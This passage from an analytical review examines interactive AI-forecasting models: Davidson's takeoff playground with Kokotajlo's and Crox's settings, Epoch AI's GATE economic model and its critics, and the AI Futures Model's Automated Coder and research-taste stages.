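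Almost two years earlier, he had published a story about how he expected the next five years to go. The model's dates were close enough to the story's that he "tentatively" made the model's figures part of it. But when he wrote the story, he was thinking in terms of Cotra's framework, with a median training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹. The story and the recipe therefore started from the same belief, so their agreement is not independent evidence for 2028.

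The agreement is still informative because Kokotajlo wrote the story from intuition, before Davidson's equations for investment and automation existed, and the recipe used those equations. If the model had given 2035, he would have had to give up the requirement, the story or some part of the model. He learned that his beliefs were consistent with each other, at least under Davidson's equations.

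The figures for 2024 and 2026 should in principle be a better test than the predicted singularity because their dates come sooner. But Davidson warned that the percentage of tasks AI can do would be hard to measure. Someone checking the 32% would first have to decide what counts as a task and when an AI can readily do it.

### Two ways to spend ten minutes

Kokotajlo encouraged everyone to spend ten minutes with the playground and proposed two exercises. The first was to try to make the model match your existing intuitions about the dates and speed of takeoff and "see how hard it is". The second was to go through the top five or ten inputs one by one, change each to what you think it should be, skip any you have no opinion on, and watch what each change does.

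In the matching exercise, readers start with the date they expect and adjust the model's settings until it produces that date. Kokotajlo wanted them to notice the difficulty of doing this. If the date depends on a training requirement that a reader finds absurd, two of that reader's beliefs conflict. The exercise doesn't settle whether it is legitimate to keep a setting found this way.

Davidson found it difficult to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless full automation was very hard to achieve. If partly capable AI earns trillions of dollars, investment rises and research speeds up, so the largest training runs soon exceed any modest training requirement. A reader who expects decades of gradual automation and a low training requirement will struggle to find settings that give both.

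The critic who had edited the code did not accept that we can learn much about the world from this. He described a case in which AI quickly automates some easy tasks, a shortage of good data holds up the rest, and disappointed investors pull out. Takeoff would then be slow even if full automation needed only modest computation. The playground has no input for data or investor disappointment, so a reader who expected this case would also find it hard to match, and would be wrong to conclude that the expectation was incoherent. The exercise cannot show whether the difficulty comes from the reader's beliefs or from the model's omissions.

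Setting the inputs one by one keeps readers from choosing values to get a particular date, provided they decide on each value first. But any input they leave alone keeps Davidson's value, so a reader with no opinion about the parallel-research penalty in effect adopts his. A reader who changes the training requirement and looks at the chart before setting the gap will see a result from the middle column of the table above, where AI in the early 2020s is already doing a substantial share of all work. The effect of each change also depends on the changes made before it, so an input's apparent effect partly reflects the order.

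Kokotajlo's recipe is a fairly good example of the second exercise. He changed three of the four highest-ranked inputs, gave his reasons, and changed the gap together with the requirement. It would be stronger evidence if he had written down his values before seeing any result, but his comment does not say whether he did.

### Finding where two groups disagree

Another commenter used Kokotajlo's setting to argue that funders and safety researchers disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. His impression was that Open Philanthropy and the average funder expected it to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did. He guessed that the middle 70% of safety researchers would put the training requirement within two orders of magnitude of 10³¹. On a bell curve with that spread, fewer than 1% of researchers would choose Davidson's default of 10³⁶ or anything higher.

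The playground let both sides compare their estimates on a common scale. The commenter's central value is also the median in the site's aggressive Monte Carlo run, so the site already showed that the difference changes the forecast by about ten years. He wanted Open Philanthropy to look for the cruxes behind the gap and spend part of its budget as if the researchers were right.

But his claim rests on his impression of what the two groups believe, not on a survey of either. In the replies, one person suggested that the groups might differ because people who expect AI soon are more likely to become safety researchers. Kokotajlo answered that the rest of the world leans towards later dates because people don't want to sound like cranks, and that he preferred to argue about the question itself. They could see from the number where they disagreed, but it gave neither side a reason to change their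 view.

*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay, put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at 2%. A reader pointed out that the site's aggressive Monte Carlo run gave about 28%, with a median training requirement only one order of magnitude below the essayist's own 10³². The essayist entered 10³³ in the playground and found that world output would be growing by more than 30% a year by about 2032, close to his own date for a world without delays, so the inputs were not the main source of the disagreement. He attributed his lower estimate to regulation, war and the poor state of robots, none of which the model includes, and to doubt about the model itself.

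The reader accepted that this explained the different medians but doubted that it could explain a fourteenfold difference in the chance before 2030, since there was surely some chance of no serious delay. The essayist agreed that 3–6% would have been better and raised his published figure to 5%, and later to 18%. This is a rare case of someone changing a public forecast after a comparison with a playground, though the comparison was only part of the reason. The essayist said the revision mostly reflected how hard it was to draw the curve he wanted with the sliders on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and that the new curve put an unrealistically high probability on the next few years.

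### Updating the inputs

In 2025 John Crox updated the model with newer data. Scott Alexander later used his post, *Takeoff speeds update*, to compare Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Crox replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which raised the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training runs from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold. He also lowered the training requirement to 2 × 10³² FLOP, using an estimate of what AI could already do.

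| Inputs that Crox changed | AI could do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet because the site does not allow fine adjustments. The aggressive one reached full automation in 2026 and the conservative one around 2035. His overall mean was 2030.

The growth rates are based on measurements, but a user still has to decide which input to change when new evidence arrives. Crox kept the returns to software at 1.25 and raised the growth of research effort to 140% a year, because 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3, the yearly improvement in algorithms that Epoch AI had measured. Kokotajlo had responded to similar evidence by doubling the returns. Either change speeds up software progress today, but their effects differ once AI does the research, because higher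 returns make each doubling of software take much less time than the last and faster human hiring does not. The growth of spending on chips after the wake-up mattered less, since raising it from 19% to 40% a year shortened takeoff by only about four months.

The other change is more open to dispute. Crox assumed that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks and had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He got the new requirement by combining this with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six more orders of magnitude. He called the 2.5% hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable, while 0.25% or 15% would shift the results substantially.

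This method has an advantage over estimates based on biology because it starts from an AI that people can test. It also changes how the FLOP gap affects the forecast. Davidson fixed the training requirement and measured the gap downwards from it, so a wider gap meant that useful AI and full automation both came sooner. Crox fixed the ability of present AI and measured the gap upwards, so a wider gap means a higher training requirement and a later date. Two readers who widen the gap because they believe the hardest tasks are very hard can therefore see the date move in opposite directions, depending on which end of the gap they hold fixed.

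## GATE, Epoch AI's growth model with adjustable inputs

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025. The model calculates how much the world should invest each year to be best off in the long run, whereas on takeoffspeeds.com the reader chooses how fast investment in AI grows once people notice its value. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and economists call a quantity "endogenous" when a model calculates it instead of taking it as given.

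Epoch AI wanted a model that economists and AI researchers could debate together. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build GATE, describe the two ends of that debate in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year, which Potlogea and Ho call explosive growth.

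### From money to automated work

GATE has three modules, for AI development, automation and the wider economy. They form a loop in which spending on computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output provides more money to spend.

The AI development module converts spending on chips, research on better chips and research on better algorithms into effective compute. The returns to software research have the same default as in Davidson's model, 1.25, but GATE also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level. Progress slows steadily as software approaches the cap. After a 100-fold improvement, halfway to the cap in orders of magnitude, the same research effort produces progress at half the rate it would without the cap.

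Building chips in a hurry is expensive. If x is the number of chips added in a year as a share of the existing stock, Epoch AI's default values multiply their ordinary cost by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and adding as many chips as already exist costs 10 times the ordinary price. Beyond that point, spending ten times as much in total buys only about twice as many chips.

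The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do. Its default training requirement, about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, comes from Cotra's report, but in GATE it covers all economically useful tasks, including physical ones. At the start, AI can do about 10% of tasks. That share stays constant until training compute passes a threshold, then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

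An input called the FLOP gap fraction sets how large a training run must be before automation begins to rise. The largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) was 10.8 orders of magnitude below the training requirement, and the fraction is the share of that gap over which automation rises. At the default of 55%, automation begins to rise at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. AI can also make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer, which by default counts as up to 300 times more training. The largest run therefore has to grow only about 230-fold before AI can do more than it does now.

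Expressing the gap as a fraction reduces a problem on takeoffspeeds.com, where lowering only the training requirement could imply that AI was already doing much of the world's work. In GATE the gap narrows automatically when the requirement falls, but it also widens when the requirement rises. Raising the requirement by 4.5 orders of magnitude, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, raises the threshold where automation begins to rise by only two orders of magnitude. A reader who raises the requirement because they think full automation is extremely hard therefore delays partial automation much less than they might expect.

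The same module calculates how many AI workers the world's chips can run. Matching one human takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. Epoch AI assumes that 10²⁸ FLOP a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025. That would supply 10,000 workers if all of it went to the hardest task, or about 300 million if it all went to a task halfway up the logarithmic scale.

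### The substitution parameter

The wider-economy module combines the work of people and AI into effective labour, then combines that with buildings and machines to get world output. It uses Davidson's formula for effective labour, in which plenty of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The substitution parameter, ρ, is always negative, and the further below zero it is, the stronger the effect and the more the tasks that AI cannot do limit output.

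The default value of ρ is −0.65. Epoch AI took it from published estimates for whole economies, which correspond to values between −1.22 and −0.15. The midpoint of those values is −0.69, but the difference is small compared with the range of −0.2 to −5 that Epoch AI considers possible.

The table shows the maximum factor by which effective labour could grow if AI provided unlimited labour on the tasks it can do and people did the rest. This maximum depends on whether people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks.

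| ρ | AI does a third of tasks, workers stay | AI does a third, workers move | AI does half, workers stay | AI does half, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.6 | 11 | 32 | 64 |
| −0.65 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| −5 | 1.08 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 2.3 |

Output rises less than effective labour until buildings and machines catch up. At the default settings, a 5.8-fold rise in effective labour initially raises output about 3-fold.

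### The planner

In GATE, a single imaginary decision-maker called the social planner runs the world economy in place of companies and governments. The planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. It picks the plan that gives an average household the most well-being over all future time. By default, it knows exactly how automation will unfold.

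Well-being in a given year is

(c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where c is consumption and η, with a default of 1.45, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Well-being in later years counts for less, by about 5% a year.

A rough calculation shows why such a planner invests so much. If consumption today is 1, cutting it by a quarter for one year lowers well-being by 0.31 units. A year with ten times today's consumption gives 1.43 units more than a year at today's level, or 0.89 after discounting if it is a decade away. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile if it brings the tenfold richer world forward by about four months. Potlogea and Ho make the same argument in dollars. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so it is worth paying a great deal to get there sooner.

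### The inputs on offer

Epoch AI's documentation lists 35 inputs, not counting the optional add-ons, in three groups: AI and compute, research and development, and general economics. The last group includes the starting sizes of the world's economy and workforce. The table lists the inputs that matter most for the results below.

| Group | Input | Default | Range Epoch AI considered |
|---|---|---|---|
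| AI and compute | Training requirement (FLOP) | 3 × 10³⁶ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| AI and compute | FLOP gap fraction | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| AI and compute | Steepness of the cost of adding chips quickly | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Research | Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Research | Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 times | 100 to 10¹² times |
| Economics | Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.65 | −0.2 to −5 |
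| Economics | Yearly discount on future consumption | 5% | 3% to 7% |

In Epoch AI's experience, the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction and the returns to hardware and software research affect the results most. In the documentation, Epoch AI promised a fuller analysis of the inputs' effects.

Readers could change inputs one at a time within the permitted ranges or load a preset. The paper *GATE* mentions presets that put the inputs at the median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile of published estimates. The 5th and 95th percentile presets are much more extreme than their names suggest, because if the inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are as low as their 5th percentile is far below one in twenty.

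### Results that the authors did not believe

At the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. From the economy's starting size of $110 trillion, that adds about $25 trillion in a year, instead of a little over $3 trillion. Potlogea and Ho call the 23% figure "extremely unlikely".

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, each put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell tried to construct a case in which it happens by supposing that AI able to do every non-physical task arrived immediately and that about a quarter of all work could be automated without new equipment. AI would then have to take over all of that work by 2027, and there would be no time for the new output to pay for factories and robots. Working through the case left him slightly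 less convinced.

The result for investment is even further from reality. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. In March, Epoch AI had announced a figure of 20%, or nearly $20 trillion, and called it unrealistic. Large AI companies spent around $50 billion a quarter in 2024, so GATE's figure is roughly 125 times what they spent that year. It is also 50 times the $500 billion of commitments that include OpenAI's Stargate project. Spending has risen quickly since then, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. That is close to $40 billion a year, or about 1/600 of what GATE's planner spends in 2025.

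Readers could enter actual spending as the starting value, which defaults to $200 billion. But the planner can immediately choose a very different amount, so the input does not keep the forecast close to actual spending.

Potlogea and Ho offer two possible explanations. The world may invest far too little in AI, because companies capture only part of the benefit or because investors copy one another. Alternatively, the model may leave out something that investors take into account, such as future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, or the cost of robots. They could not identify the main cause, but they thought the result should move readers at least somewhat towards the view that the world underinvests. The evidence for that is thin, because the same model gives a growth rate for 2027 that its makers reject, and the planner invests so much partly because the model treats full automation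 as certain.

### Three brakes

Potlogea and Ho write that, while developing GATE, the team looked for missing forces that might "tame" its results. The team added three options, which are off by default.

The first option is a research wedge, which represents the gap between what research is worth to the world and what the company that pays for it can earn. Epoch AI implements it by dividing research spending by a constant. This also makes the research less productive, so Epoch AI calls the option quite conservative. But even a large wedge has a small effect at the default settings, because research progress in GATE depends on spending raised to the power of only 0.14. If a wedge of 10 means that research advances as though it had a tenth of the budget, progress falls by only 28%, since 0.1 to the power 0.14 is 0.72. This is probably one reason the wedge barely changed investment in 2025.

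Investor uncertainty lets the planner doubt that AI can learn every task. A reader enters several possible ceilings on automation and the probability of each. In the documentation's example, investors give a 50% chance that AI stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at four fifths, and 20% that it reaches all of them. When AI passes the halfway point, they abandon the first possibility and raise the other two to 55% and 45%. (The paper's equation would give 60% and 40%.)

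Automation in the simulation always continues to the highest ceiling on the list, whatever investors believe. If full automation is on the list, investors' doubts about it delay investment but don't prevent full automation. To simulate those doubts being right, the reader has to remove full automation from the list. Epoch AI reports that results stay similar up to the ceiling as long as AI can do a large enough share of tasks.

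The labour option stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs, which makes the remaining tasks a tighter bottleneck (see the table of ρ values). When AI can do 40% of tasks, the default ρ limits effective labour to 2.2 times its starting level if workers can't move, and to 3.7 times if they can.

Potlogea and Ho then turned on all three brakes, with a wedge of 10 and a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. World output grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, which they compare with the fastest growth East Asian economies reached in the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around full automation. With the labour option off, the other two brakes lowered first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is over $16 trillion.

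This is good evidence that these three brakes, at these strengths, do not stop a boom in GATE, but weaker evidence about a world where investors remain uncertain. By the time AI can do 40% of tasks, the planner has seen automation pass 30% and knows that the lower ceiling was wrong. The 12% therefore applies to an economy that started cautiously and has recently become certain of full automation.

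Potlogea and Ho's published run with all three brakes also kept ρ at −0.65. They report that much stricter values usually fail to prevent large accelerations, but someone sceptical of explosive growth could reasonably ask to see a run that combines a stricter value with all three brakes. With ρ at −5 and no workers moving, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise effective labour by only 15%, although this bottleneck would still disappear once AI could do every task.

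Potlogea and Ho worried that the more brakes they added, the more they had to ask whether they were "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". This is why the options are off by default. That keeps their expectations out of the main run, but readers first see a version in which only the cost of building quickly slows investment, and its authors don't believe the numbers. Setting each brake from evidence would avoid both problems, but there is little evidence to use. The paper lists the size of the wedge among the inputs that remain highly uncertain.

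### What no setting can produce

GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own algorithms without needing more chips or a larger economy. Many AI researchers take this possibility seriously. Money is the only input to research in GATE, and AI speeds research up only by making the world richer, whereas in Davidson's model AI joins the research workforce directly.

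At the default settings, software efficiency grows by 70% a year at first. A tenfold increase in that pace would fit ten years of progress, about a 200-fold improvement, into one year. Because progress depends on spending to the power 0.14, this speedup would take 14 million times as much money. Starting from $5 billion a year, spending would have to reach about $70,000 trillion, more than 600 times world output. The true figure would be higher, because this calculation ignores that ideas become harder to find. Epoch AI also considered values up to 1 in place of 0.14, which would greatly reduce the spending needed. But the money still has to come from world output, and Potlogea and Ho say that explosive software progress in GATE would require the whole economy to grow by something like 1,000% a year.

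GATE also leaves out growth from new technology outside AI, which is one of the main ways AI could speed up growth. In the model, everything could become automated without anyone inventing a better engine or medicine. The paper *GATE* explains that including such progress would often make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner's calculation, which chooses investment, cannot easily handle unlimited future consumption.

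It is also hard to make GATE produce a slow future. Benzell entered the highest training requirement the page would accept, 10⁴¹ FLOP, and what he called the most pessimistic settings available. World output still grew by 10% in 2030. He thought a model of this kind should at least allow for no takeoff. The FLOP gap fraction probably explains part of his result, because raising the requirement that much increases the compute at which automation starts by only two orders of magnitude. He does not say whether he also turned on the three brakes.

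Fradkin changed the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%. Full automation came a bit later, and the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. Both came later because a smaller fraction means automation begins nearer to the training requirement, just as a narrower gap delays full automation on takeoffspeeds.com. Fradkin found it suspicious that an input whose value nobody knows could shift the results so much, but he also complained that growth became enormous within two or three years regardless of the settings. The second complaint is more serious, since a one-year delay is small for such an uncertain input.

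### Criticism from both sides

Benzell and Fradkin had other objections that adjusting the sliders cannot address. GATE uses a single substitution parameter for all pairs of tasks, so the user must choose one value that covers even pairs as unrelated as trimming hedges and driving a bus. Benzell doubted that anyone could estimate it. He advised users to choose a value further below zero than they think is right for a typical pair, because a few irreplaceable tasks will hold back the economy even if most tasks are easy to substitute.

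He also wanted to set the saving rate himself. In GATE the planner's preferences determine how much the world saves, and readers can change this only indirectly, through η and the discount rate. Benzell had suggested a simple saving rate to one of the model's makers a year earlier. He argued that actual saving depends on government deficits and on who earns the income. If AI takes over all work, income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it.

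Benzell also thought the model gave too little weight to physical work. It treats an AI without a body as a perfect substitute for a miner or a cleaner. Fradkin agreed that building the necessary robots could be slow, and compared it with replacing every car with an electric one, which is still far from finished. *GATE* acknowledges this limitation, and also that the model leaves out data shortages, competition between companies, and new tasks for people. Potlogea and Ho also mention that sceptics have cited the slow spread of new technology through the economy as a criticism.

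AI researchers have made the opposite criticism, mainly because the model leaves out a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho treat the objections from both sides as one reason to give the results some weight, but errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are similar in size and timing. Robots and slow adoption matter most for the next few years, while AI that does its own research matters more later, so GATE could easily be too fast for 2027 and too slow after that.

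Benzell and Fradkin still found GATE useful. Fradkin valued it as a way for technologists and economists to understand each other because it makes both groups' assumptions explicit. Benzell praised it for separating the computing power used to train AI from the computing power used to run it, a distinction he had not seen economists think hard about. He said that if a model combines numbers that each seem reasonable and the result is silly, either one of the numbers is wrong or people should prepare for an explosion. He leaned towards the first explanation and thought Epoch AI leaned towards the second.

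### Errors that look right

The program looks for the planner's best plan by starting with some plan and repeatedly changing it in whatever direction improves well-being. When the search fails, the page shows a plan that is not the best one, and the charts may look no different from those of a successful search.

Epoch AI says that changing the inputs slightly to check for such failures is especially important "when results are unintuitive". This makes sense for someone with time for only one check, since strange results are more likely than ordinary ones to be errors. But results that match the reader's expectations then get less scrutiny.

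Suppose a reader tries 100 settings and the search fails for 10 of them, giving six results that look strange and four that look about right. If the reader checks only the strange results, they may find all six errors but will miss the other four. Those four match what the reader already thought, so the playground seems to confirm their view more often than it should. The reader can avoid this by running the same check on every result they intend to quote. The playground recalculated in real time, so the extra checks would have been quick.

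The check can flag a correct result, because a sharp change can be real, for example when a small change in an input moves automation past its threshold. It can also miss an error if the search fails in the same way at neighbouring settings, since nothing then changes sharply. Another version of Epoch AI's documentation includes the warning about errors but not the advice on checking for them, and doesn't mention the playground.

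### Predictions that are not forecasts

The announcement, *GATE*, uses stronger wording than the documentation, which warns that the outputs are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. The announcement states that "GATE predicts" AI investment may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and that automation will raise growth to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3%. Economists often call a model's implications predictions, and the announcement warns readers not to treat the results as precise. But if someone repeats the claim without that warning, it reads as a forecast from an institute known for its data on AI.

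Something like this happened to the 23% figure, GATE's default growth rate for 2027. The page for Benzell and Fradkin's episode says that the paper makes "some bold claims" and gives this figure as the most striking one. The hosts spend much of the episode estimating the chance that it comes true. Fradkin points out only near the end that plenty of people at Epoch AI expect takeoff to take more like 30 years. People who saw only the headline were probably more likely than the hosts, who had read the paper carefully, to mistake the default for Epoch AI's view.

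Potlogea and Ho also use the outputs as evidence about the real world. They report that their simulations show large accelerations "more often than not" and say that this makes confident scepticism hard to justify. But that frequency depends on the ranges of the inputs, and GATE assumes by default that AI can eventually do every task, so it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts that assumption. Their main conclusion needs much less support, because it only rejects estimates below 1% or above 99% for the chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century.

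In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) calls GATE the most complete model it knows of for AI automation's effects on the whole economy. It reports that, in the model, over a fifth of yearly output goes back into AI even when investors are unsure how much AI can automate. Potlogea and Ho's figure of 15% for the first year also included the research wedge, which may explain the difference. Epoch AI says GATE still needs calibration against real data, and changes to its equations and inputs, before it gives realistic predictions. In the same review, Epoch AI also announced a separate interactive model for 2026, which would project current trends in AI companies' revenue and computing power over the next few years.

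## The AI Futures Model and its five main sliders

The AI Futures Model simulates one leading AI company whose systems write code and choose experiments. It leaves out the automation of chip factories and of the wider economy, whereas GATE covers the whole world economy but does not include AI that does its own research. The AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025 together with the site aifuturesmodel.com.

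### Coding, choosing experiments, self-improvement

The AI Futures Project divides a run of the model into three stages. In stage one, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In stage two, AI learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researcher, and human researchers become obsolete. In stage three, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. All three stages use the same equations.

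As in Davidson's model, effective compute grows partly through software efficiency, S, whose yearly growth rate is

research effort / S^β

where β sets how much harder each improvement is than the last. At Lifland's median, which is about 0.315, every doubling of S cuts the growth that a given effort buys by about 20%. Research effort is a product of two things:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

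Throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments. Taste is the skill of picking research directions and experiments and learning from the results, so it determines how valuable each experiment is.

Stage one raises throughput. The company spreads its coders and some of its chips over many coding tasks, and the model combines their work with the formula that Davidson and Epoch AI used for the economy. The substitution parameter is −2 by default, which makes bottlenecks tighter than Davidson's −0.5 does. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of the coding tasks, total coding labour would rise at most 2.8-fold, compared with 8-fold at −0.5. The model then takes the square root of coding labour, because doubling the number of coders does not halve the time the work takes, and combines the result with the chips available for experiments.

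These steps remove most of the gain from AI. Lifland's median estimate at the release was that AI help was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers. (The site at first showed 1.6 because nobody had updated it after a late change.) Taking the square root reduces this to 1.34, and accounting for the limited supply of chips leaves software research only about 10% faster under his settings.

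The Automated Coder arrives when AI working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. Human coders might still be useful at that point, but the company could do without them.

In stage two, the model measures taste in standard deviations from the median researcher. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations up, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies the gain by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it outperforms. The company's taste is the average taste of those who remain. It rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, then faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgment.

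This part has the least evidence behind it. The project estimated how fast AI's research taste climbs from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland cited a survey with 12 responses for the assumption that each standard deviation of taste improves ideas by the same factor, and recommended a huge grain of salt. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who later built the eight-parameter model, doubted that the assumption holds far above the human range, where nine standard deviations would mean ideas 50 times as good. He also thought that averaging researchers' taste undervalues the few top people who set the direction for everyone else. Lifland had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time. Another reader objected that researchers acquire taste by running experiments and that it goes stale as the field moves on, whereas in the model it rises with effective compute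 alone.

Stage three depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. If every doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, then taste is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Growth accelerates if m is larger than β. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of research speed then takes

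2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's medians are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which gives 1.2, so doublings get 20% longer. The ratio falls below 1 in 38% of his simulations. In the median case, then, AI's taste can't sustain the acceleration by itself, and the rise to superintelligence also needs more chips. The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

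### How time horizons set the requirement

The model needs to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes, which is the same kind of number as the training requirement in Cotra's spreadsheet. The project takes it from METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, in three steps:

1. It calculates how effective compute would have grown if only people had done the research. This turns METR's chart of time horizon by release date into a chart of time horizon by effective compute.
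2. It extends that trend until the time horizon reaches a length that someone has judged sufficient for an Automated Coder. The effective compute at that point is the requirement.
3. It draws the S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, so that the curve reaches 100% at the requirement and matches the estimated help that coders get from AI today.

Time horizons have no further role in the model. One of its developers told Kwa that another method, such as biological anchors, could supply the requirement instead, and that the team wanted to use several methods but ran out of time before the launch.

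A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the second step. Kwa estimated that time horizons currently rise about 8-fold a year and effective compute about 45-fold. Eight-fold is three doublings, so each doubling takes about a 3.6-fold increase in effective compute, or 0.55 orders of magnitude. The table gives the extra effective compute needed, in orders of magnitude, if AI starts from a time horizon of half an hour and a working year has 2,000 hours.

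| Time horizon required | Every doubling costs the same | Every doubling costs 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| One year | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Three years | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 130 years | 10.5 | 4.8 |

If AI needs a horizon of 130 years, the requirement differs by nearly six orders of magnitude between the two columns. A one-month horizon with equal doublings gives almost the same requirement as a 130-year horizon with shrinking doublings.

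### What a visitor can change

The home page has three main graphs with five sliders beneath them. According to the AI Futures Project, these five of the model's 33 parameters have the biggest influence on the results. The rest are in an advanced section, which also has checkboxes that turn off parts of the model to simplify it. Other pages have an interactive diagram of the equations, the authors' forecasts and an analysis of how sensitive the results are to each input.

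Kwa concluded from that analysis that three inputs matter most for the date of the Automated Coder: how long the time horizon now takes to double, how much easier or harder each further doubling gets, and how long a time horizon the Automated Coder needs. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's taste improves.

Kwa knew the subject well but still found the number of parameters overwhelming. He could not find all the equations in one place, since the site keeps many of them in drop-down sections, and he felt he had to trust whoever had chosen the values. He also wanted the charts to respond in a tenth of a second, but they took about a second because the calculation runs on a remote server. He got a clear picture of the model only after an hour of conversation at the project's office.

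Kokotajlo told a reader that he and Lifland preferred different settings for various parameters. The site opens with a required time horizon of 130 years, which is Lifland's 125 rounded. Kokotajlo used three years and agreed with Kwa that 125 was "complete overkill". Kwa thought even three years was far more than AI would need before coding stopped being the bottleneck. Nobody can check these numbers directly. By one reader's count, METR's longest tasks took a person about 16 hours, and 130 working years is about 16,000 times as long.

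The meaning of such a long horizon is also unclear. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with less. Another reader pointed out that METR gives its AI systems only basic tools. With better tools, an AI might do an Automated Coder's work at a much shorter measured horizon. The project replied that METR had since tested other tools, but said it would be reasonable to lower the requirement a bit for this reason.

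### One slider and five dates

One slider sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets. It works like r in the two-input example, but applies to the effective compute each doubling needs. At 1, every doubling needs effective compute to grow by the same factor, and below 1, each needs a smaller factor than the last. People who set it at or near 1 reported very different dates for the Automated Coder.

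| Who | Slider | Other settings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 1 | not listed | 2049 |
| An EA Forum user | 1 | apparently the site's defaults | 2042 |
| A developer of the model | 0.99 | the site's defaults | January 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | 1 | his own | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | 1 | his own, with a doubling time of about 4 months | 2030 |

With the slider at his preferred value, Kokotajlo got a date of 2029. Kwa's range in the research note for METR runs from 2028 to 2049, but Kokotajlo noted that the slider also goes above 1, where each doubling gets harder, and that readers can push the Automated Coder as far into the future as they like.

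The required time horizon probably explains most of the gap between 2034 and 2042. Going from three years to 130 takes about five and a half more doublings. In the table of requirements, these doublings require 0.6 orders of magnitude if each one takes 10% less than the last, and 3.0 if they all take the same amount. Lifland and Kokotajlo can therefore disagree 40-fold about the required horizon and still get dates a year or two apart when the slider is well below 1, but the gap widens when it is moved to 1.

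Three orders of magnitude would take less than two years at Kwa's estimate of the current pace, not eight. But in the model, growth in computing power and research staff slows. In Kwa's approximation of its figures, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, and eventually only 1.25-fold. Pushing a requirement past 2030 therefore delays it a long time. The authors' other settings differ too, so the horizon is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kwa's 2049 is harder to explain, because he does not list the settings behind it and the EA Forum user got 2042 from the same value.

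The project argues for a value below 1 because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. AI's time horizon would then be infinite, and a trend of equal doublings never reaches infinity.

A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement rejected the premise, arguing that an AI with a ten-year horizon is already superhuman because a software engineer who codes for a quarter of a 40-year career does ten years of coding. He suspected that a one-month horizon might be enough. He expected the horizon to keep doubling steadily past that point, as the ratings of chess programs have kept rising long after they beat every human.

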